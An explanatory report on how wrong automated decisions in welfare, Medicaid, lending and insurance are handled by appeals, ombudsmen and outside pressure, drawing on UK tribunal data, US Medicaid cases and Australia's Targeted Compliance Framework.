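# Why wrong automated decisions are often corrected through outside pressure instead of appeals

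## What appeal channels are for, and what counts as outside pressure

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect suspected breaches or ineligibility and trigger a penalty, suspension, refusal or ban, with or without human approval. Public agencies use it to stop benefits and raise debts, insurers to refuse claims, and online platforms to close accounts. A 1998 statute lets a computer make British social security decisions on its own, so long as an official is responsible for its operation.

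A wrong decision is an adverse decision that someone should not have received, given the true facts and the applicable rules. An organisation's correction channel is the whole system it uses to learn of such decisions and repair them, including notices, appeals, checks and remedies. Most channels begin with internal review, in which the organisation reconsiders its own decision. Many then offer independent review by a separate body, such as a tribunal or, for some social media bans, a certified dispute body. If the channel does not correct a wrong decision, outside pressure still may. Outside pressure means action by the press, politicians, campaigners, courts, regulators, auditors or ombudsmen.

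### One claimant's route

Marian, an invented claimant, receives Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). A program compares the department's records with bank data and wrongly attributes to her the savings of another woman with the same name and date of birth. Those savings would be large enough to disqualify Marian from the benefit.

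Marian's payments stop before anyone has decided whether she qualifies. This is a suspension, and DWP's *Suspending Universal Credit* explains that staff cannot suspend only part of the award. Marian cannot appeal against it. She can ask the office to change its mind, and the department's *Suspension and termination guide* names only one further step, a challenge in the courts. David Rutley, then a minister at the department, confirmed in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2021) that claimants can appeal only the later decision that they are not entitled. The wait for that decision can be long. Stevens's *Risky business* describes claimants who went without benefit for months after the department flagged them as a high fraud risk. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 constituents with suspended payments had contacted her.

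Suppose the department then decides that Marian is not entitled. She has a month to ask for "mandatory reconsideration", an internal review by the office that made the decision, and she must normally go through it before she can reach a tribunal. According to the government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, asking is free, but Marian cannot reclaim the cost of any evidence she pays for. The review also covers the whole claim, so a person who still has part of an award could lose it by asking. The office then sends a notice with its reasons and the evidence for them. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the average wait for that notice is 79 days, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*.

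If the answer is still no, Marian has another month to appeal to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which is independent of government. The appeal is free, according to *Appeal a benefit decision*. The department has 28 days to respond, and the tribunal's staff send Marian an evidence bundle. Citizens Advice's *Appealing against a benefit decision* advises claimants to check the bundle for gaps and ask for a hearing, since people who answer questions in person, by phone or by video are more likely to win. Marian can claim travel costs and lost pay. The tribunal can replace the department's decision with its own, and the department must then pay what it owes.

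The larger burden is the wait. Cases that the tribunal closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, and 129,000 were still open at the end of June, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* puts the average at 18 weeks at the start of 2013. Even claimants who win may not be paid promptly. Strode's *After you've won* relays advisers' reports that the department is slow to carry out tribunal decisions on Universal Credit. A claimant who loses can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only by showing an error of law.

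The ombudsman is separate from this ladder. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints of unfair or unlawful administration and usually can recommend remedies but not order them. The one responsible for British government departments has been called the Public Service Ombudsman since 1 October 2026, with unchanged powers. Marian must first complain to the department and then, within 12 months of learning of the problem, persuade an MP to refer her complaint. The *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967*, which created the office, generally bars the ombudsman from investigating matters that the person could take to a tribunal or court, unless it would be unreasonable to expect them to do so. Marian would therefore take the refusal of benefit to the tribunal, while the ombudsman might look at how the department treated her along the way. The ombudsman can demand documents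 and examine witnesses as a court can, and may pay a complainant's expenses. The investigation ends with a report and recommendations.

The last channel is judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the department acted lawfully but does not decide afresh whether Marian should have the money. A court can quash a decision or declare a policy unlawful, and the department must obey. To bring a case, a claimant needs the court's permission, usually a lawyer, and a willingness to risk paying the other side's costs. Judicial review is the only legal route for some grievances. Besides suspensions, Strode, in *CPAG's new Judicial Review Project*, lists delays in giving reconsideration decisions, refusals to extend the time limit for requesting one, and decisions to recover an overpayment. The delays and refusals are ways the internal review itself can break down.

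### Case correction and system correction

Suppose that Marian wins at the tribunal and the department pays her arrears. This is case correction, which means fixing a wrong decision about one person. The matching program still treats a shared name and birth date as proof of identity, so its next run will make the same mistake about other people. People it has already misidentified who did not appeal are still without their money. System correction means removing the cause of the error and fixing the decisions about everyone it affected, including those who never appealed.

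The tribunal decides only Marian's case, so the judge has no duty to find out how many other claimants the program has mixed up, and no power in her appeal to order the department to rewrite it. British law also limits what a successful appeal can do for others. Under section 27 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, often called the test case rule, a higher ruling that the department has misread the law helps other claimants only from the date of the ruling. In one case on the legal database BAILII, the department had been leaving certain percentages out of its disablement pension calculations, and a claimant won on the point on 24 July 1995. The department then recalculated other people's pensions, but in its view the rule allowed increases only from that date, however long the underpayment had lasted. The rule covers errors of law, so it would not affect a case of mistaken identity like Marian's,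 but it could matter a good deal where programmers have built a misread regulation into the software.

Scholars of administrative justice, who study how public bodies decide individual cases and handle challenges to those decisions, make a similar distinction. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* takes the phrases "getting it right, putting it right and setting it right" from a book by Buck, Kirkham and Thompson. Getting it right concerns the original decision. Putting it right is close to case correction. Setting it right means improving how an organisation makes its decisions, which is close to system correction.

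British officials recognise the difference too. The Cabinet Office's *Handling of Ombudsman cases guidance* (2022) tells departments to take steps to prevent any failure from happening again, and to ask why their own complaints systems did not resolve a complaint that the ombudsman later found justified. These instructions call for an attempt at system correction, but they apply after an ombudsman's finding, not when a claimant wins a reconsideration or an appeal.

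### Built in or outside

Tribunals and ombudsmen are hard to classify. They are independent of the department, which in one sense makes them outsiders, but Parliament created them to deal with grievances against the state. Independence is therefore a poor test. For someone in Marian's position, it matters more whether a stage will act without anyone taking a special interest in the case, and whether the department must comply. From here on, a stage counts as built in if it starts routinely and binds the organisation, and as outside pressure if it depends on attention or discretion.

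| Stage | How it starts | Must the department comply? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | On request, by right | Yes, in that case | Built in |
| Tribunal | On appeal, by right, usually after internal review | Yes, in that case | Built in |
| Ombudsman | On an MP's referral, at the ombudsman's discretion | No | Outside pressure |
| Judicial review | With a judge's permission | Yes | Outside pressure |
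| Press, politicians, campaigners | When someone takes an interest | No | Outside pressure |

The ombudsman's place in the table is open to dispute. In a foreword to Kirkham's survey of the office's first forty years, the then ombudsman argued that neither the need for an MP's referral nor the lack of binding power had seriously reduced the ombudsman's effectiveness. That is an office-holder's own assessment, but departments do often comply, although they do not have to. In 2026 the government accepted, with qualifications, that DWP had committed maladministration over changes to women's state pension age, and apologised, but it rejected the ombudsman's recommended remedy. Beyond the Vote's summary of the *Letter from Paula Sussex* (2026) records the ombudsman's disappointment.

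When a public body resists, the ombudsman turns to Parliament, but even getting a report there can be difficult. After the Charity Commission went to court over two critical reports, the House of Commons had to intervene in September 2025 so that the ombudsman could lay them before MPs, according to UK Parliament's *Charity Commission Board must take responsibility for 'staggering' decision* (2026). The referral rule will also stay. The minister Nick Thomas-Symonds defended it in March 2026 as a way for backbench MPs to hold the government to account, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). On that view, the ombudsman exists partly to bring political attention to complaints, which is what outside pressure means here.

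The Upper Tribunal is a borderline case. Its rulings are binding, but an appeal needs an arguable error of law and, in practice, an adviser who can spot one. It still counts as a built-in channel because it continues the ordinary appeal. Audits can be built in or a form of outside pressure. An audit is built in if auditors check a sample of decisions every year and the department must correct the errors they find, even if the auditors come from outside the department. A single critical report that ministers may ignore is outside pressure.

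### Accuracy, professional judgement and a fair hearing

People also disagree about what makes a decision acceptable. The standard account comes from the American law professor Jerry Mashaw, whose *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) studied disability benefits in the United States. Mashaw described three rival ideals, and *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024) reduces each to a question about the claimant. Under "bureaucratic rationality", the question is what the claimant's true circumstances are, and a good process finds out accurately at a reasonable cost. Under "professional treatment", it is what the claimant needs, as a doctor or social worker would judge it. Under "moral judgement", it is what the claimant deserves, and the claimant must have a full and fair opportunity to make their case.

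Data matching belongs to bureaucratic rationality. By that standard, Marian's suspension is a factual mistake, and because the standard weighs accuracy against cost, a department might accept some such mistakes to keep checking cheap. By the standard of a fair hearing, the process was defective because her payments stopped before she could answer, and it would have been defective even if the savings had been hers. A department can therefore truthfully report that its matches are mostly accurate without addressing claimants' complaint. Daly, in *In Defence of Mashaw’s Administrative Justice Models*, suggests that automation has made it clearer that people sometimes expect professional care or a fair hearing from officials whose job was never to provide either.

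The British scholar Michael Adler attached a typical remedy to each ideal. Bureaucratic rationality goes with internal review, professional treatment with a second opinion or a complaint to a professional body, and moral judgement with an appeal to a court or tribunal. Adler also added three models drawn from newer styles of public management, including a "managerial" model whose typical remedy is publicity. On this scheme, a newspaper story about a failing agency is an ordinary part of administrative justice rather than a sign that the rest has broken down. Daly objects that Adler's additions describe management and redress more than how officials treat individuals. This is fair as a defence of Mashaw, but redress is what matters here, and Daly accepts that Mashaw's models do not reach "setting it right". Those models help explain what was wrong with the decision about Marian, but they offer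 little help with how to find and remove the fault in the program.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. A lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare describes this method as centralised, active and costly, and its examples are reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and raise the alarm.

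Appeals work like fire alarms, in that the department learns its program has confused two women only if one of them objects. A random audit is the equivalent of a patrol. It rechecks a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed.

McCubbins and Schwartz defended "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints. It can be a sensible way to save effort, because the people an agency harms usually know about it sooner than an inspector would, and the prospect of a complaint may keep officials careful. On this view, overseers have not necessarily neglected an agency that corrects itself only after a public outcry, since the outcry is how oversight was meant to work. How far this defence applies to automated enforcement depends on whether the people affected can tell that something has gone wrong and have the means to complain. An interest group with lawyers in Washington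 is well placed to do both. Marian knows she has lost her income, but she may not be able to tell from her letter that another woman's savings are the reason.

### The claim, and what would count against it

This report examines the claim that built-in appeal stages often correct individual cases but seldom correct systems, so a fault in automated enforcement tends to last until outside pressure ends it. Appeals do correct many decisions. Of the 31,000 benefit appeals that the tribunal closed between April and June 2026, about 20,000 went to a hearing, and 60% of those, or some 12,000, ended in the claimant's favour, nearly all without press coverage. Most of the closed appeals concerned Personal Independence Payment, which involves assessing how a disability affects someone's life, so the total is weak evidence about data matching. For Universal Credit, 45% of hearings ended in the claimant's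 favour.

These percentages are overturn rates, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. The error rate is the share of all decisions, appealed or not, that are wrong. It cannot be inferred from an overturn rate, because people who persist as far as a hearing are unlikely to be typical.

The claim would be seriously doubtful if organisations regularly traced a run of successful appeals to a common cause and then, unprompted, repaid people who had never complained. It would also be weaker if random audits found few wrong decisions among people who hadn't complained, since system correction would then have little left to fix. Evidence that outside pressure also often fails would count against the second half of the claim.

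The best-known evidence comes from scandals, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and Britain's suspension of Child Benefit payments based on faulty travel records. Scandals are a biased sample because they include only faults that became public. Suppose automated systems develop 100 serious faults, organisations quietly fix 90 of them, and journalists expose eight of the other ten and force a repair. Outside pressure would account for every correction in the press coverage, but only eight of the 98 corrections overall. The bias can also run the other way, because press coverage omits faults that nobody notices. If many faults go unnoticed, the scandals understate how badly the built-in stages perform.

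Official reviews face the same difficulty. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Ombudsman Review*, due to report in February 2027, is considering whether English ombudsmen should do more to investigate systemic problems before they escalate. One option is the own-initiative investigation, which an ombudsman can open without an individual complaint. In a November 2026 update, the commission traced the review to an earlier study of major scandals, which had found that public bodies too often miss the early signs of failure. One example it gave was Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system that led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of branch managers. A study of disasters can show how warnings were missed, but not how often a warning was heeded and no disaster followed. Evidence of that has to come from records that exist whether or not a case became famous, such as complete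 appeal statistics and random audits.

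## Why most people hit by a wrong decision never appeal

A tribunal can correct only the decisions that reach it, and where figures exist, most adverse decisions never do. To get a ruling, the affected person has to learn of the decision, understand it, conclude that the organisation is at fault, file a challenge, supply evidence and keep pursuing it. If the person stops at any step, a wrong decision usually stands.

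The classic account of the early steps is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, which the American scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat published in the *Law & Society Review* in 1981. They divided the making of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they recognise that something has harmed them, blame when they decide that someone else is at fault, and claim when they ask whoever they hold responsible for a remedy. They argued that many more disputes are dropped in these early stages than later, and that courts have no record of the ones dropped early.

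In the same journal issue, Richard Miller and Sarat used a survey of about 5,000 American households to measure the later losses. Of every 1,000 grievances, people took 718 to the other side and only 50 to court. For discrimination, the figures were 294 and 8. People turned down for a job or a flat seldom learn the real reason, so it is hard for them to tell who is to blame. People refused by a computer program are often in the same position.

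Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) explains why people give up in their dealings with the state. They distinguish learning costs (finding out what exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, phone calls and fees) and psychological costs (stigma, stress and loss of control). They wrote mainly about claiming benefits and using other public services, but an appeal imposes all three again on someone who has just been refused. Herd and Moynihan stress that governments choose how heavy these burdens are. For example, an agency can ask a claimant for a document or look in its own files.

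### Learning of the decision and understanding it

Marian, the invented claimant whose Universal Credit stopped because of another woman's savings, would notice as soon as a payment failed to arrive, but people can lose health cover without knowing it until they need treatment. DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Tennessee, had been insured for years through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2019 the state launched a new eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. According to a class action that Davis joined, the system filled in an address where she had never lived and sent her paperwork there. KFF Health News reports that her family was uninsured for nearly two months and that a hospital cancelled planned procedures. If the time limit for an appeal runs from the date of a letter, someone in Davis's position can lose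 the right to appeal before learning of the decision.

Some adverse decisions do not look like refusals. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* reports that mental health advocates complained in 2024 that Michigan was automatically enrolling disabled people in Plan First, which covers little beyond contraception and sexual health. People moved into Plan First still had some Medicaid coverage, so some may not have realised what they had lost. The state changed its system in January 2025 to address the advocates' concerns, though it says it was not correcting an error.

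Even when a notice arrives, it may not give a reason the person can use. A class action in Florida alleged that the state did not properly explain why it was ending people's Medicaid, or that they could appeal before losing it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid*. Florida denied the allegations. Marian's letter might not identify the account that put her over the savings limit, and a reviewer looking at the same bank data might also miss the mistake.

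### Knowing who decided

People also need to know which organisation to challenge. In October 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued two rulings on a refused loan where the paperwork had hidden this. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian post office, had applied for a BancoPosta loan, which Poste sells and Deutsche Bank provides. According to the regulator's note, quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane*, Poste collected the applications and picked a suitable product, while the bank alone assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision. The contracts described each company as merely processing data on the other's behalf. The Garante found that each was acting for its own purposes, and that neither company's privacy notice had properly explained the other's role. It fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000.

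According to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know*, the bank told the regulator, the Garante, that applicants receive only the outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. This applicant learned more because a platform open to some Poste staff showed her income and existing debts. She asked both companies to delete her data, but her complaint to the Garante named only the bank. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, reports that the Garante asked whether she wanted to add Poste, because its initial review suggested that both companies were involved. Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", but the Garante replied that brevity does not excuse leaving out essential information.

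An applicant who had not seen part of the file this way would naturally send a challenge to Poste, which had not made the decision. The rulings do not find that software refused the loan, and the complaint concerned the use of personal data, not the reasons for the refusal. The rulings are therefore evidence about only one precondition of an appeal. They came in October 2026, on a complaint filed in January 2024.

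### Blaming the system or oneself

Someone who understands a decision still has to conclude that the organisation got it wrong. Felstiner and colleagues observed that people who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do see it that way. People easily blame themselves when a refusal cites a figure or a missed deadline. A claimant who reads that she earned too much may assume she misunderstood the rules.

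Official replies can strengthen that impression. When KFF Health News asked about refusals in Michigan, Deloitte's spokesperson said that people may lose eligibility for many reasons and that the firm had found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people. Most refusals may well be correct, but this does not help a person tell whether hers is. People may also not know whom to blame. Deloitte has run Michigan's system since 2006 under contracts worth roughly $768 million, yet one of its executives has said that the states own such systems and direct how they operate.

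### Filing, supplying evidence and persisting

Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare inflammatory arthritis, got through the remaining steps with difficulty. She applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. She qualified through Freedom to Work, a programme for disabled adults with jobs. In September the state refused her, citing incorrect income information and saying she was not disabled.

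Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of Disability Rights Michigan, believes the state's eligibility system failed to identify Noon as disabled, even though the state already had that information. The system should have counted only half of her earnings, but it counted more and put her over the limit. Noon says that when she phoned for help, state workers knew nothing about the programme. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicines while she challenged the decision, and her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down. The state approved her in January 2026.

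Michigan and Deloitte did not answer detailed questions about Noon, and both deny any systemic fault. The evidence for a computer error therefore comes from Kolosova's account and from state documents that KFF Health News reviewed. Kolosova says her organisation hears from perhaps two or three people a month about refusals under the same programme, and that she could not get a meeting with officials to find the cause. In an earlier KFF Health News report, another advocate said the system routinely failed to recognise some disabled adults. The number of calls cannot show how common the fault is, because it leaves out people who never contact an advocate.

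Filing an appeal can be hard work. HMRC, the British tax authority, sent a 14-page letter to parents whose Child Benefit it had stopped. Software that drafts complaints may make this easier, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Sending the evidence doesn't always help either. *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint*, a filing by the American advocacy group Upturn, alleges that some Deloitte systems failed to register documents people had uploaded through an online portal, and that those people then lost their coverage for failing to return them.

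Evidence is hardest to find when an organisation acts first and leaves the person to disprove its conclusion. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could show otherwise. That could mean finding payslips from years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. Marian would have to prove that she has no other account. Her own bank statements can't show that, and the bank that holds the other woman's savings will not discuss them with her.

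Persistence often depends on finding someone who knows how to get around the official process. Lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project told KFF Health News that they could often restore an eligible person's Medicaid by contacting the state agency's general counsel directly. Most Floridians do not know they can do this.

### Why losing the income first deters people

On a simple calculation, an appeal is worth bringing only if the amount it would recover, multiplied by the chance of winning, is greater than what the person would lose in time, money and strain. For a wrongful debt of £150 and an even chance of winning, the expected gain is £75. A claimant who would lose two days' wages by appealing may sensibly pay the debt, even though she does not owe it. A program that wrongly takes small sums from many people may therefore produce very few appeals.

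Losing a whole income makes V much larger, which gives the person a stronger reason to appeal, but it also raises C. The claimant has to borrow, fall behind on rent or go without medicine while she waits, and she has less money for phone calls, travel and medical reports. The delay hurts her more than the department, which keeps the money in the meantime. The average wait at the British tribunal is 37 weeks, so of two claimants with equally good cases, one may get a hearing and the other give up because only the first has enough savings to wait.

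The High Court in London accepted a version of this argument in 2020, in a case brought by Michael Connor about Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work. Claimants could receive payments while they waited for a tribunal, but not while they waited for mandatory reconsideration. The court held that it was unlawful to make these claimants go through the review before they could appeal. The ruling did not cover Universal Credit.

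Herd and Moynihan argue that administrative burdens are hardest on the people with the fewest resources for dealing with them. Poverty, illness and disability are often why someone needs a benefit, and they also make it harder to open letters, meet deadlines and argue on the phone. Noon had run a bank, called herself "tech-savvy" and found a specialist lawyer, but she still wanted to give up several times. The people who drop out are therefore probably worse off, on average, than those who reach a hearing.

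### The arithmetic of attrition

A simple formula shows how the losses combine:

share corrected = share who understand × share who appeal × share who persist × share overturned

Each share counts only the people who got through the previous step, and "understand" includes finding out about the decision. If 80% of the people affected by 10,000 wrong decisions understand what has happened, 8,000 remain. If 10% of those appeal, 800 remain, and if 80% of the appellants persist, 640 reach a ruling. If reviewers overturn half of these decisions, appeals correct 320 of the original 10,000, or 3.2%. The percentages are invented, but they show which improvements would matter most.

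| Change to the example | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 320 |
| Everyone understands the decision | 400 |
| Everyone who appeals persists | 400 |
| Reviewers overturn every wrong decision they see | 640 |
| 20% appeal instead of 10% | 640 |
| 50% appeal instead of 10% | 1,600 |

A flawless reviewer would still leave 9,360 wrong decisions in place. Doubling the appeal rate would correct at least as many decisions as making the reviewer flawless. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the product of the shares that get through each step, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. If only one person in ten appeals, improving the other steps can't raise the total above 10%.

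The shares may not change independently, since a clearer notice might raise understanding, appeals and persistence together. The last share also differs from a published overturn rate, which includes appeals against correct decisions.

### What the figures show

The best recent data come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans get their public health insurance. The plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024 insurers made 52.8 million of these decisions and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

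That works out at roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so appeals overturned about 9% of all refusals. About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. The figures cover decisions by staff as well as by software. Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to dispute a refusal, or may find it easier to do so informally.

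The 2025 figures for the largest insurers cannot show how many people never appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage, where a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The rate was 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers, so the rate has not necessarily fallen from 80.7% in 2024. Federal rules require insurers to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

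The British evidence is rougher. Before October 2013, most claimants could appeal straight away, and the department would review the decision and forward the appeal to the tribunal if it did not change the decision. Since then, claimants have had to go through mandatory reconsideration first and then file the appeal themselves. The tribunal received about 507,000 social security appeals in 2012–13 and roughly 110,000 in 2014–15. The extra step cannot account for the whole fall, because the department was also carrying out fewer fitness-for-work assessments, and reconsideration corrected some decisions that would otherwise have gone to a judge.

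By 2020, according to the department's own figures, claimants had appealed about 9% of some four million decisions on Personal Independence Payment, the disability benefit, and tribunals had overturned about 5%. The four million include awards that claimants were happy with, so the 9% is not comparable with the American rate. Tribunal totals also don't show how many people stopped after an unsuccessful reconsideration. Finding out how many stopped, and why, would mean following the same claimants from one stage to the next and asking those who stopped whether the department's explanation had convinced them or the wait had worn them out.

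### People who do not appeal because the decision was right

A low appeal rate may be no cause for concern. Many people who are refused know that they do not qualify, and a doctor may accept an insurer's view that a cheaper treatment should be tried first. The attrition formula applies only to wrong decisions, so using it on the 4.1 million American refusals requires knowing how many were wrong.

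The Medicare Advantage figures leave a wide range for the number of errors that went uncorrected. Assuming every reversed refusal was wrong, that number is zero if all the unchallenged refusals were right, and about 2.9 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably in between, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. KFF also notes that some reversals may mean only that the first request lacked the right documents, so a reversal doesn't always show that the refusal was wrong.

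Between 2019 and 2024 the appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. If most people who didn't appeal had weak cases, the overturn rate should have dropped as more of them came forward. This suggests that many people who didn't appeal would have won. The evidence is not conclusive, because the mix of treatments and insurers changed over those years, and doctors may have become better at writing appeals.

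System errors can cause many people to lose benefits while they still qualify. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, reported in 2024 that about 100,000 eligible people in Texas had lost Medicaid because of errors in the eligibility system. That figure does not show how many of them appealed.

An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly. Suppose an agency sends its usual notice to 1,000 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 100 of them appeal and 60 win. It sends another 1,000 a plainer notice with a partly completed appeal form, and 200 appeal and 110 win. The easier process has led to 100 more appeals and 50 more wins, so about half of the additional appellants had a case that a reviewer accepted. If wins had risen only to 62, the usual notice would have been deterring mainly people with weak cases. The experiment would not measure how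 many of the 800 people who received the easier form and didn't appeal were wrongly refused. To find that out, someone would have to recheck a random sample of their cases.

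## Why internal reviewers miss errors built into the system

People who challenge an automated decision usually have to start with internal review. Reviewers correct many mistakes, but they often miss errors built into the system. A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer knows something the original decision-maker did not, reads the rules differently or doubts the software's output. When the error is built in, the reviewer often sees the same record, applies the same rule and trusts the same output.

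Any of these problems can cause a careful reviewer to miss an error. A reviewer who reads every page of Marian's file will still conclude that she has too much money, because nothing in it shows that the savings belong to another woman. If the department's programmers had instead misread a regulation and the staff manual repeated the mistake, a reviewer who checked the decision against the manual would find it correct. Even if the file contained a clue, such as a different address on the account, a reviewer who knows that the program is usually right might never look at the address once the program had marked the match as confirmed.

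Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. If the original check misses one error in 10, and a reviewer independently misses one in 10, only one error in 100 gets past both. But if every reviewer misses an error for the same reason, adding more of them won't catch it.

### A change in the law that never reached the software

Since 2018 Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people on unemployment and related benefits who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to do other compulsory tasks. Outsourced employment services firms, known as providers, set most of these tasks and record a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. After five demerits, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone found capable enters the Penalty Zone, where a first failure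 without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, a second costs two weeks' and a third leads to cancellation. The person then goes at least four weeks without the benefit and has to apply for it again.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

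According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the software was not changed and still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. It gave officials no chance to decide against cancellation, and they did not consider the question themselves. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agencies unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only about 16% of the people using providers.

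The fault began with a misunderstanding at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework. Its policy staff thought the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment's new wording meant. The policy staff saw the amendment as bringing the law into line with existing practice, so they planned no changes to the process.

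In April 2021, a year before the new law took effect, Services Australia staff noticed that a draft of the bill no longer contained "must". They told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia staff accepted this answer from the department that had made the mistake, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that the agency raised the matter again.

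### Why the quality checks found nothing

Both agencies had ways of checking their decisions. DEWR reviewed demerits and the compliance histories of people close to a penalty, and it tested the software before each release. Those tests compared the code with the department's business rules, which set out what the system was supposed to do. Nobody had changed the process to reflect the new law, so code that correctly carried out the old process would pass the tests.

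Quality checkers at Services Australia assessed whether the law supported each decision, but they were unlikely to flag automatic cancellations because the agency assumed these were lawful. A separate team investigated cases of serious harm to customers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought that team would probably have missed the error too, because it looked for signs of poor administration, and there were none by the agency's own understanding. Finding the error required comparing the whole process with the Act.

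Between April 2020 and May 2024, DEWR's staff did find four other faults, all coding errors that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long or put them there too early. The errors affected 1,326 people, and one error came from the fixes for two others. In these cases the software did something its designers had not intended, and testing against business rules can reveal that kind of fault.

Waiting for complaints would probably have been worse. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, found that none of the 1,326 had ever complained. This is a partisan outlet's summary of an advocacy group's paper, but it fits the earlier evidence that few people appeal. Internal testing was still slow. DEWR's staff spotted the first coding error in April 2020, and the department was still finding penalties that the error had wrongly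 caused in July 2023.

### Ten months from warning to pause

External lawyers noticed the missing discretion in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. By then, the unlawful cancellations had gone on for 17 months. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the problem, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The final advice arrived in September 2024.

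The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the delay of almost ten months unacceptable. He did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as the lawyers raised the risk, but concluded that by March it knew enough to act. By carrying on, DEWR made job seekers bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. The pause did not fully work, because another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a related provision.

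DEWR did not announce the pause, but in late November 2024 it briefed the ombudsman's office and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), the main umbrella body for Australian welfare charities. ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), a letter to the minister, cited the department's estimate that up to 1,000 people might have lost payments unlawfully. The ombudsman announced an own-initiative investigation in February 2025.

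This sequence only partly supports the idea that faults last until outside pressure ends them. DEWR stopped the cancellations on the advice of lawyers it had hired, before the ombudsman or ACOSS knew of the problem. But it found the error by luck, since nobody had asked the lawyers to look for it. DEWR did not write to the people affected until June 2025, after months of press coverage and during the ombudsman's investigation. It is unclear from the timing alone whether the coverage and investigation made DEWR write sooner.

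### Compensation based on the same records

All 985 cancellations were unlawful, but some may not have been wrong in the sense used here, because an official who had considered the person's circumstances might still have cancelled the payment. DEWR therefore decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if it had applied the law properly.

DEWR's reviewers began with the department's own computer records and, based on these, recommended payment for 603 people. The records lacked enough information about the other 361, so DEWR invited them to send more. Only 54 did, and DEWR recommended payment for 37 of them. It recommended payment for another 11 people after checking the records again. By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended about A$936,000 for 651 people, roughly two-thirds of those affected.

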